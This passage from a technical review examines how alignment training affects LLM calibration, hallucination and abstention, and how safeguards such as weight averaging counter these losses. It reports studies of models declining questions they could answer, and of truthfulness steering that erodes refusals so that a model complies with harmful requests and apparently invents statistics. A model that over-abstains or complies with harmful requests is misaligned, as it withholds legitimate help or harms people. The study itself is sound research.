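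Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, showed that the measured effect of alignment on calibration can depend heavily on the metric. Expected calibration error (ECE), which usually checks only the confidence in the model's top answer, fell after alignment in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on humanities questions. In those same cases, static calibration error (SCE), which checks the confidence in every option, rose (meaning worse calibration) or hardly changed.

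The effect of alignment also depended on how confidence was extracted. Alignment lowered SCE by up to 6% in some cases when Oh and Hwang scored each option by the least likely token in its text, but raised it for every model on every task when they used the probability of the option's letter. They regard the letter as the stricter test because the texts of the options can be nearly identical, such as four numbers that differ only in the exponent. Their conclusion that alignment consistently harms calibration applies to SCE calculated from letter probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who also scored all four letters, found the same.

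### Changing the temperature

If alignment merely inflates confidence, temperature scaling is the obvious way to deflate it. With logits z and a temperature T,

confidence = highest value of softmax(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Engineers usually choose T by minimising the loss on a set of questions with known answers. If two options' logits differ by g, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is σ(g/T), so a gap of 3 gives 95% confidence at T = 1 and 73% at T = 3.

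Suppose two models, C and D, each answer 100 two-option questions:

| Model | Logit gap | Questions | Right answers | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (T = 3) | 3 | 100 | 73 | 95% | 73% |
| D (T = 2) | 4 | 50 | 44 | 98% | 88% |
| D (T = 2) | 2 | 50 | 37 | 88% | 73% |

Scaling lowers C's ECE from 0.22 to almost zero, and D's from 0.12 to about 0.01. A user who accepts only D's answers with confidence above 80% will now be right 88% of the time. C's 27 wrong answers still have the same confidence as its 73 right ones.

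Temperature scaling never changes how a model's confidence ranks its answers when each question has two options. With more options, it can reorder a few answers with similar confidence, because the result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. To separate answers with identical probabilities, a method has to use other information about which answers are wrong, as training with rewards that score confidence tries to do.

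### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Fitting a temperature takes questions with known answers, and a handful isn't enough. With five per task, He and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant's calibration worse on some tasks. They tried matching the base model's probabilities instead:

T* = the T that minimises the average of KL( p_base ‖ softmax(z / T) )

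This was the only method they tested that improved calibration on every task. It works because the base model's probabilities contain far more information than five right-or-wrong results, but it requires a well-calibrated base model.

Luo and colleagues found this approach flawed because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose the aligned model picks A with 90% confidence on a two-option question, and the base model gave A only 30%. No temperature can bring the aligned model's confidence in A below 50%, so the best match is an infinite temperature. (The paper extends this to any number of options, with exceptions.) In their experiments, the temperature kept climbing when they fitted it only to such disagreements. Including disagreements in the fitting data makes the aligned model underconfident, since it is often right where the base model was wrong.

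Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), fits the temperature only to questions on which both models choose the same answer. It needs no labels, yet on MMLU it did about as well as scaling with labels:

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature from labels | ECE, temperature from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
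| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

The labelled version was limited by having only a small set of questions for each subject. Luo and colleagues also report that DACA raises the accuracy of the answers that pass a fixed confidence threshold. Lowering inflated confidence should have this effect because fewer answers then pass, and raising the threshold on the original scores would do much the same.

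DACA also works with a base model other than the aligned model's own. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model, it cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. Gemma's confidence doesn't measure GPT-4o's uncertainty before alignment. It presumably gives a rough estimate of how hard the questions are, which is enough to set one temperature. Successful recalibration is therefore poor evidence that an aligned model has kept its own uncertainty.

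A later method, Dual-Align, also uses cases where the base model and its assistant disagree. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared the two models' predictions layer by layer. When the models chose the same answer, their predictions stayed similar throughout, but the assistant's final confidence was higher. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

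Dual-Align mostly matches the base model's confidence on questions without a sharp split. As the split gets sharper, it gives more weight to matching how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the later layers. It cut the ECE of the Llama 3.1 8B assistant from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for scaling with labels. Because the method produces a single temperature, it improves the level of confidence but barely changes the ranking.

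The layer comparison offers some support for the view that alignment only distorts confidence. When the models agree on an answer, alignment seems to leave the computation mostly intact and inflate the final confidence. But alignment has changed the computation when they disagree, so there may be no original uncertainty about the new answer to restore.

### Signals that still rank answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, argue that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty without erasing it. They tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated, but their probabilities better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely above chance, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo.

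Plaut and colleagues also used the surviving signal to decide when a model should abstain. They needed only 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold, and abstaining below it raised the model's score when each wrong answer lost one or two points. However, they tested no base models, so their results show that the signal remains in the stronger chat models but not how much of it alignment removed.

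Methods that compare several answers to the same question have performed worse. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from an aligned model and grouped similar answers. For 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. The measured disagreement on those questions is always zero, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5 by definition. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, still had an AUROC of 0.60 on them.

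Repetition of answers depends heavily on how developers train the model. It affected 1% of questions for the Qwen3 14B base model and 28.5% for the assistant trained from it, but only 0.5% for an assistant from the Tülu 3 lineage. An assistant from that lineage had an ECE of 0.25 on Luo and colleagues' medical questions, so a model can be badly overconfident and still give varied answers.

The AUROC figures come from very different tests:

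| Study | Task | Signal | AUROC in aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Multiple choice | Probability of the option letter | 0.52 to 0.86 |
| Huang and colleagues | Short factual answers | Semantic entropy over samples | 0.51 (0.78 in base models) |
| Liu | TruthfulQA, all questions | Token entropy | 0.52 |
| Liu | School maths | Token entropy | 0.72 |

Only Huang and colleagues' row includes a base model for comparison, and it shows a severe loss. But that row covers one signal, measured on factual recall, while the best evidence that information about uncertainty survives comes from multiple-choice option letters and maths. A model could easily keep a usable sense of uncertainty about maths while losing most of it about obscure people.

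Different measures of confidence can also diverge after instruction tuning. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares average stated confidence with average answer probability across combinations of model, task and prompt. The correlation was 0.26 for base models and about zero for instruction-tuned ones. In instruction-tuned models, both measures are often near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show that either measure has stopped predicting whether answers are correct.

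### Reading the layers inside

Huang and colleagues looked for uncertainty inside the model using the logit lens, which converts each layer's internal state into a prediction of the next token. In Mistral-7B, a wrong answer's lead over the alternatives stayed near zero until roughly the last 15% of the layers, then grew sharply. Confident right answers followed almost the same pattern, so the researchers found no early warning that an answer would be wrong.

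The logit lens shows which token a layer favours, but a layer could carry information about reliability in another form. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) looks for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict whether its answer is right. In two reasoning models, the probe beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. It worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through the layers, and its performance on new datasets declined in layers closer to the output. This fits the idea that the model has the information and fails to report it.

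A probe might instead detect how obscure the subject of a question is, which predicts errors but isn't the model's own uncertainty. Such a probe would still be useful to anyone with access to the model's internals. The two results also don't directly conflict, because Huang and colleagues compared only answers with a probability of at least 0.95. Training and testing a probe on such answers alone would show whether confident errors can be detected from the model's internals.

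*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some of a model's sense of uncertainty survives alignment. The researchers found a direction in base models' internal states that corresponds to confidence. In all three model families tested, adding this direction to the internal states of the instruction-tuned versions changed their stated confidence. This alone might show only that the direction controls which number the model writes, but ECE fell when the researchers also estimated accuracy from the internal states and steered the stated confidence to match.

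Internal readouts also have limits. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* was trained on TriviaQA and transferred well to another set of questions about named people and things. Its calibration and ranking both weakened on SimpleQA, where the models were least often right and a warning would have been most useful.

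## Whether training against hallucination has costs of its own

Developers can also train directly against false statements, by rewarding accurate responses or teaching a model to decline. Like other alignment training, this can over-fit. Under a well-known theorem, a calibrated language model has to make some false statements, which seems to be a more basic problem. If calibration in that sense were the same as honest confidence in answers, developers would have to choose between honest confidence and eliminating false statements.

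### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from a rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday and where. To make the conditions as favourable as possible, the paper assumes that the training documents contain no errors, that each has at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt.

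The argument starts from a statistical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 20% of a sample consists of facts that appear exactly once, then about 20% of the next facts from the same source will be ones the sample didn't contain. A calibrated model reproduces the statistics of its source, so about 20% of its statements should also be new. But the model can't tell from its training data which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. For example, there are thousands of false statements about what someone ate for lunch on Tuesday for each true one. Nearly all of the model's new statements are therefore false.

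The theorem makes this exact. Under its assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √( 6 ln(6/δ) / n )

where M is the share of the training data made up of facts that appear once, n is the number of documents, and e^(−s) is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model produces with equal probability and compare that probability with the group's average probability in the source. The result runs from 0 to 1.

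Suppose a model trains on a million documents, each stating one fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear exactly once, so M is 0.2. Suppose also that there are 100,000 false statements for every true one and that δ is 0.01. The last two terms are then 0.003 and 0.006, so a perfectly calibrated model must produce false statements at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the minimum drops to 14%. With 0.2, it falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees that the model will produce any false statements.

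In general, the bound cannot be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that generates random unseen statements for a share M of its output and repeats facts from its training data for the rest. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most a share M of its output is false.

The theorem also does not explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or why it would invent references, since most published papers appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination, may have another cause, such as limited capacity.

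### Two meanings of calibration

In this theorem, calibration is a property of the text a model generates. In other research on alignment and overconfidence, it usually describes the model's confidence in its answers, which can stay calibrated even when the generated text does not.

In the earlier example of the obscure chemist's birthday, a base model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Any date it outputs is almost certainly false, even though 0.3% is the right confidence in it. After post-training, the model might output "I don't know" instead. It then makes no false statement, and if a user asks how likely 3 March is, it can still answer 0.3%. The only loss is that its output no longer resembles the training text, where people who write about a chemist's birthday usually give the date.

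Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to prompts and to abstention. In their model of arbitrary facts, the training text answers some questions and declines others. If it answers 90% of them, a model that always declines has a miscalibration of 0.9, which is large enough for the theorem to permit an error rate of zero. The result therefore places no limit on how truthful an assistant can be, but it does imply that a truthful assistant must differ from a good predictor of text.

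Kalai and Vempala blur the distinction at one point. They reprint the GPT-4 plots of confidence before and after reinforcement learning, and write in the caption that their model suggests such a result, with less hallucination in exchange for worse calibration. They acknowledge in the same caption that the plots show confidence in multiple-choice answers. That is the other kind of calibration, which the theorem does not require to get worse.

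Giving up calibration doesn't guarantee fewer falsehoods either. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use the same framework but study a simpler quantity, which they call innovation. It is the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model with any innovation very probably hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If a model assigns 10% of its probability to unseen statements, and one unseen statement in 100,000 is true, then on average almost all of that 10% goes to falsehoods. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

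That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for facts like someone's birthday or what they had for lunch, but wrong for anything a model can work out, such as a sum nobody has written down before.

### Making a model worse calibrated on purpose

If the theorem's bound is a good guide, raising miscalibration while holding M fixed should reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by repeating a small part of the training data.

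The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, trained on film facts such as the actor, director and year. As M rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50%. Counting about 6% of the examples extra times then halved the rate in some cases.

Next they fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 synthetic biographies. For T5-Small, with M at about 28%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The drawback was that the model's accuracy when prompted for a particular fact, such as someone's birthday, stayed about the same, when it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

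The effect of timing depended on the model's design. In the two T5 models, repetition at the start of training did not reduce hallucination. In the two GPT-2 models, repetition at the start reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, while repetition at the end increased it. Most of today's chatbots share GPT-2's design, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to them. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which sets only a minimum hallucination rate. Raising miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the actual rate can still rise.

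Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, so it samples uncertain ones less often. They also warn that the model may start producing the repeated facts too often. The benefit and the risk could be largely the same effect. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies and 30 are false. After the repetition, 40 of the 100 come from the repeated set and are correct, while the other 60 are still false 30% of the time. That leaves 18 false biographies, a 40% reduction, although the model is no more reliable about anyone outside the repeated set.

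The experiment implies very little about confidence in answers. Its miscalibration concerns how often the model generates each statement, and the researchers didn't test whether the model's confidence in an answer matched its accuracy. The experiment is therefore no evidence that an overconfident assistant hallucinates less. Huang and colleagues' aligned models were far more overconfident than their base models and made many more confident errors.

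### Better biographies, worse answers elsewhere

A more common approach is to train a model to prefer accurate responses. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefit extends beyond the kind of text used in training. They had two Llama assistants write several biographies of each person in a set of famous people, then scored the biographies with FActScore. From these they built about 2,750 preference pairs for each model, marking the more accurate biography in each pair as preferred. They then trained the models with five methods, including DPO and several related methods.

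The tests covered new biographies, open-ended requests for information, questions with a false premise, and short factual questions. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, including those for the researchers' remedy, which adds preference pairs about single facts. RSO and CPO are variants of DPO.

| Training | Biographies | Open-ended | False premises | Short facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
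| DPO | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| DPO with single facts | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% |
| RSO | 89.8% | 70.9% | 47.3% | 70.8% |
| RSO with single facts | 88.1% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| CPO | 91.3% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 67.2% |
| CPO with single facts | 90.2% | 69.6% | 92.4% | 75.4% |

DPO made the model's biographies more accurate but lowered its score on false premises by 27 points. The largest performance drop the paper reports, 8.47%, matches the fall in RSO's average over the four tests, but RSO lost nearly 36 points on false premises alone. A model that learns to write more accurate biographies but then accepts far more false premises has over-fitted to its alignment task, even though that task was to be accurate.

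Llama 2 7B behaved differently. Its score on false premises started at only 23% and rose with every method, to between 34% and 44%. Its accuracy on short factual questions fell by between 1 and 7 points with every method, and in a separate test it fell further as the number of training pairs grew. Outside biographies, pairs whose two responses differed moderately in accuracy worked better than pairs whose responses differed a lot.

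Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. In under-alignment, the training is superficial and hardly changes the model's behaviour on other tasks. In over-alignment, the model picks up features of the training data that are unrelated to accuracy, such as vague praise, and carries them into other tasks. To tell these apart, they fed the tuned model's responses to the original model token by token and counted the tokens that the original would have ranked lower. Such tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in open-ended responses. They concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

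The main analysis covers Llama 2 on open-ended requests, where accuracy rose slightly. Under-alignment plausibly explains why the gain was small. It can't explain Llama 3's results on false premises, because a model can't lose 27 or 36 points while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Over-alignment fits those results better.

Their remedy assumes that a preference between two whole biographies is too coarse a signal, because it doesn't show which statement was wrong. They split the biographies into single facts and repeatedly asked the model whether each one was true. They kept the facts it judged correctly only some of the time, and paired a right verdict with a wrong one. Adding about 2,000 of these pairs to the training data improved the average score by 3.45% across models and methods.

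For Llama 3, the single facts helped most on questions with false premises, though with DPO and RSO the model still did worse on them than before any training. The gains may also come from the model simply objecting more often, since the new pairs train it to judge statements true or false. Every question in the test has a false premise, so objecting more often would raise the score. Adding questions with true premises would show whether the model now objects to those too.

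### Learning to decline

The same doubt applies to abstention training. The usual method, which worked in Kang and colleagues' experiments, is to fine-tune the model on unfamiliar questions relabeled with the answer "I don't know". As Hu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), this can cause over-abstention, where the model declines questions it would have answered correctly.

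Training a model to decline questions it can't answer is difficult partly because the model gets many facts right only some of the time. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each question and, if fewer than five are right, trains the model to decline that question. For a question the model gets right 40% of the time, this removes four right answers for every six wrong ones. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining scores 0, answering is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so declining is better. If a wrong answer loses only 0.25 points, answering is worth 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so declining is worse. The relabelled data train the model to decline as if the penalty for errors were always the same.

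Over-abstention is easy to miss because it makes a hallucination rate look better. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 questions:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 250 | 120 |
| Declined | 50 | 580 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 25% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 26% | 29% |

By the first rate, F hallucinates half as much as E. By the second, its answers are slightly less reliable than E's. If E withheld answers at random until only 420 were left, about 309 would be right and 111 wrong, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than F gives. F's abstentions therefore do no better than chance at removing errors.

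Penalizing errors doesn't fully solve this. If a wrong answer loses nine points, F scores much better than E (−780 against −1,550), but a model that declined every question would score zero, higher than both. The most direct check is to make F answer the 580 questions it declined. If it gets most of them right, it has learned to decline questions it can answer.

Published figures for leading models often leave out some of the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers. Hu and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, put the accuracy of frontier models on SimpleQA's short factual questions at around 50%, which alone doesn't show how many of the remaining questions the models got wrong and how many they declined. The study that introduced SimpleQA found that every model it tested stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. Hu and colleagues also cite a hallucination rate of 23.4%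 for frontier models on medical reasoning tasks, but this isn't comparable with the SimpleQA figure because the tasks and scoring differ.

Developers may also choose tests for reasons other than measuring an overall rate. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers cases that users had flagged. Users presumably flag responses in which they have noticed a mistake, so such a test over-represents hard questions and misses false statements that nobody noticed. It works well for checking whether a new model repeats an old one's mistakes, but not for estimating how often either model is wrong in ordinary use.

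Such reports also don't usually show which part of the training made the difference. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's and carried over its advances in factuality. Better factuality could come from abstention training, better pretraining data or longer reasoning, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

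### Refusals and false answers in the same heads

Refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance are different behaviours, but both involve declining to answer. Efforts to make a model more truthful can also affect its refusals. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing methods that adjust a model's internal states to make its answers more truthful. Both methods raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA but also made it comply more often with harmful requests.

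To study the effect more closely, the researchers trained a very small LoRA add-on on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a single direction associated with false answers. They pushed the model along this direction or away from it. Negative strengths push the model away from false answers. The middle columns show how often the model complied with harmful requests from two test sets.

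| Strength | AdvBench | StrongReject | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| −1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| −2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| −3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| −5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

Up to a strength of −2, the model gains about a point of accuracy and keeps most of its refusals. Between −2 and −3, its refusals drop sharply. Large changes to a model's internal states can disrupt it in many ways, so some of the damage at the higher strengths may have little to do with truthfulness.

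Mahmoud and colleagues trace the link to attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They switch off one head at a time and measure how much the log-probability of a right answer and of a wrong answer falls:

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.5 and the right one's by 0.1, C is the difference, 0.4, and the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers compared refusals with harmful responses in the same way to find the heads that support refusing. Many heads supported both wrong answers and refusals, and pushing the model towards truthfulness weakened them.

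They then patched the activations of the top 20 heads in the overlap to cancel their effect, and the model complied with many more harmful requests. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal. But they had been chosen partly for that reason, so the result would have been much the same even if their role in false answers were a coincidence. The evidence for the overlap also comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model.

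It is also unclear how truthful the "truthful" model was. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary model refuses a racist question about crime, while the steered model gives crime rates for six ethnic groups. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests that the model made them up. In this case, the steering seems to have replaced a refusal with a hallucination.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to protect refusals during later fine-tuning. They train sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a head's activity down into a few recognisable features, and use them to separate refusal features from hallucination features. Fine-tuning then leaves out the part of each update that would alter the refusal features. Sun and colleagues used a similar approach to protect reasoning during safety training, removing the part of a safety update that worked against it. Mahmoud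 and colleagues report that their method preserved both refusals and performance on commonsense reasoning tasks. The method depends on the autoencoders separating the two sets of features cleanly, because it cannot protect a refusal feature they miss.

### One fault or several

Hu and colleagues argue that many of these failures are forms of miscalibration and that calibration should become a main target of training and testing. They use the word very broadly, for four kinds of mismatch:

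| Kind | What should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outputs and a distribution the user asked for | Choosing 7 over 60% of the time as a "random" number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence and correctness | A confident false statement |
| Distributional | The range of outputs and the range of valid responses | Stories that all use the same clichés |
| Metacognitive | A model's estimate of its own ability and its actual performance | Guessing when it should search |

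Alignment training plausibly contributes to both confident errors and a loss of variety in a model's outputs. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which each stage, from SFT to preference optimisation, made a model's outputs less varied. Each stage similarly raised the number of confident errors in the Tülu 3 lineage. A loss that keeps moving probability towards the preferred response could cause both effects. However, Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal".

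The framework is a useful reminder to ask what a model's output should match. It's less convincing as a reason to treat hallucination and sameness as a single problem, because reducing one can increase the other. A base model that gives every possible birthday for the obscure chemist gives varied answers, nearly all of them false. Miao and Kearns reduced false biographies by concentrating the model's output on fewer facts, which is what Hu and colleagues object to in stories. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

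A model can also be well calibrated without varying its answers. This is true of a model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and is right on 60% of the questions for which it states 60% confidence. Whether the lack of variety matters depends on the task. A question about a capital city has one right answer, so nothing is lost by always giving it. A request for a story has no answer key, so someone has to decide what range of stories the model should produce before anyone can measure how far it falls short.

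## Whether general safeguards can keep the alignment and avoid the losses

Most of the remedies so far address only one cause of damage. For example, capping preference margins won't restore forgotten facts, and self-distillation won't teach a model to admit ignorance. A developer who doesn't know which kind of damage to expect needs a safeguard that works against all of them. Several simple ones exist, but most were designed to protect ability, and few studies have checked how they affect calibration.

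### Mixing pretraining text back in

One safeguard is to keep training on the old material. Ouyang and colleagues added a term for this to their reinforcement-learning objective, which became

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(t)

The first average covers the model's responses to training prompts, as before, and the second covers passages t from GPT-3's pretraining text. Training used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining passages for every response the model wrote, or about two million passages in all.

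The new term is the ordinary pretraining loss with its sign reversed. It rewards the model for still predicting French prose or news articles well, so it penalizes a change that raises the reward model's score but damages the model's French. The KL penalty does not do this, because it is computed only on the training prompts.

Mixing reduced the losses on every benchmark that reinforcement learning had damaged. The mixed model even beat GPT-3 at choosing sensible sentence endings, though it still trailed GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests and on translation. Raters liked its responses about as much as those of the model trained without mixing. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of raising β, but the reward fell substantially and the reading scores never fully recovered. Measuring the KL penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

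"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports no measurements of calibration. In theory, mixing pretraining updates into fine-tuning should help, since the pretraining loss rewards accurate probabilities, but a model could stay calibrated on web text and still be overconfident in a chat. The closest evidence is a social bias test that measured how evenly models split their probability between two versions of a sentence. The model trained with mixing split it about as evenly as GPT-3, but less evenly when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. The test has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the added confidence was justified.

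Later pipelines have kept the term but sometimes changed its data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, which presumably protects the assistant's manner more than its general knowledge. It also measures its KL penalty from the SFT model in the first round of training and from the latest checkpoint in later rounds. Because the reference moves, several small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

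### Averaging the old and new weights

Another safeguard needs no old data and no further training. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before alignment and θ for the weights afterwards, the averaged model is

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

If alignment raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.90, averaging with α = 0.25 gives 0.60. Averaging can work here because one model is a modified copy of the other, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense.

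In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared this with the usual defences against forgetting. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts, then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

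The alternatives were early stopping, two penalties on weight change, LoRA, distillation from the earlier model and a running average of the weights during training. Every method reduced the losses but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. In a separate test with PPO, averaging also did much better than a stronger KL penalty.

Lin and colleagues also tested mixing pretraining text into the alignment data, which was possible because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public. Even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, mixing did better than model averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the sample of pretraining text was too small. It held about 400 million of 1.2 trillion tokens, or 0.03%, so it may have contained very few examples of some abilities.

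The "before" model in this study was the fine-tuned chat model, not the base model. Averaging the preference-trained model with it can therefore undo damage from preference training, but not from the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

### Why an average can beat both models

It seems odd that a compromise between two models could do better than either. Lin and colleagues explain it with a simplified classifier that relies on many weak clues, each of which fails with probability p. Two models trained differently may learn different clues for the same task. The average can then use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. If each model uses n clues and they have n₀ in common, the extra benefit of averaging on similar tasks, compared with unrelated ones, is

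F( √2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n₀) ) − F( (1 − p) √n )

where F is an increasing function. If the models use exactly the same clues, n₀ equals n and the benefit is zero. With p at 0.5 and eight clues each, none of them in common, the first F acts on 2 and the second on about 1.4, so the benefit is positive.

A real language model is far more complicated, but the explanation suggests that averaging should help most in the early layers, which handle basic features, such as the meanings of words, that matter for both chatting and translating. Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

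They then gave each block its own mixing weight. In this layer-by-layer version, called heterogeneous model averaging, block k becomes

(1 − α_k) θ₀,k + α_k θ_k

The method gives each block of the network its own averaging weight, α_k. It keeps the mean of these weights fixed and searches for the values that make the aligned model's own responses most likely. This worked better than plain averaging across several training methods. Splitting the network into six or nine blocks worked less well than three, as the reward went up but reading comprehension went down. Even three to nine adjustable numbers can therefore over-fit to an alignment target.

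The gains on Zephyr-7B, a finished assistant, were modest. Averaging raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9, with smaller gains in common sense and translation. Zephyr's first-token logit gap had more than doubled during DPO, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether averaging made the model less overconfident.

They recommend an α of 0.2, which they say reduces the losses without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change that alignment made. It would be surprising if that were enough to leave alignment unharmed, so the paper may be using α in the opposite sense here, with 0.2 keeping four fifths of the change. Anyone reusing the number should test both 0.2 and 0.8.

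### What averaging does to calibration

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested how averaging affects calibration. They averaged each base model with the official assistant built on it, giving the assistant a weight between 0.1 and 0.9, so the averages could also undo damage from supervised fine-tuning. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They measured ECE on MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with up to ten options), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and a set of reasoning puzzles.

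These are some of the results from an averaging method that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Arc and straight-line averaging gave nearly the same scores on these knowledge and reasoning tests. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum word count.

| Model | Weight on assistant | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard maths |
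|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| | 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| | 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| | 1 (assistant) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| | 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| | 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.341 | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| | 1 (assistant) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 80.6% | 63.1% |
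| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 (base) | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% | 15.3% |
| | 1 (assistant) | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% | 19.9% |

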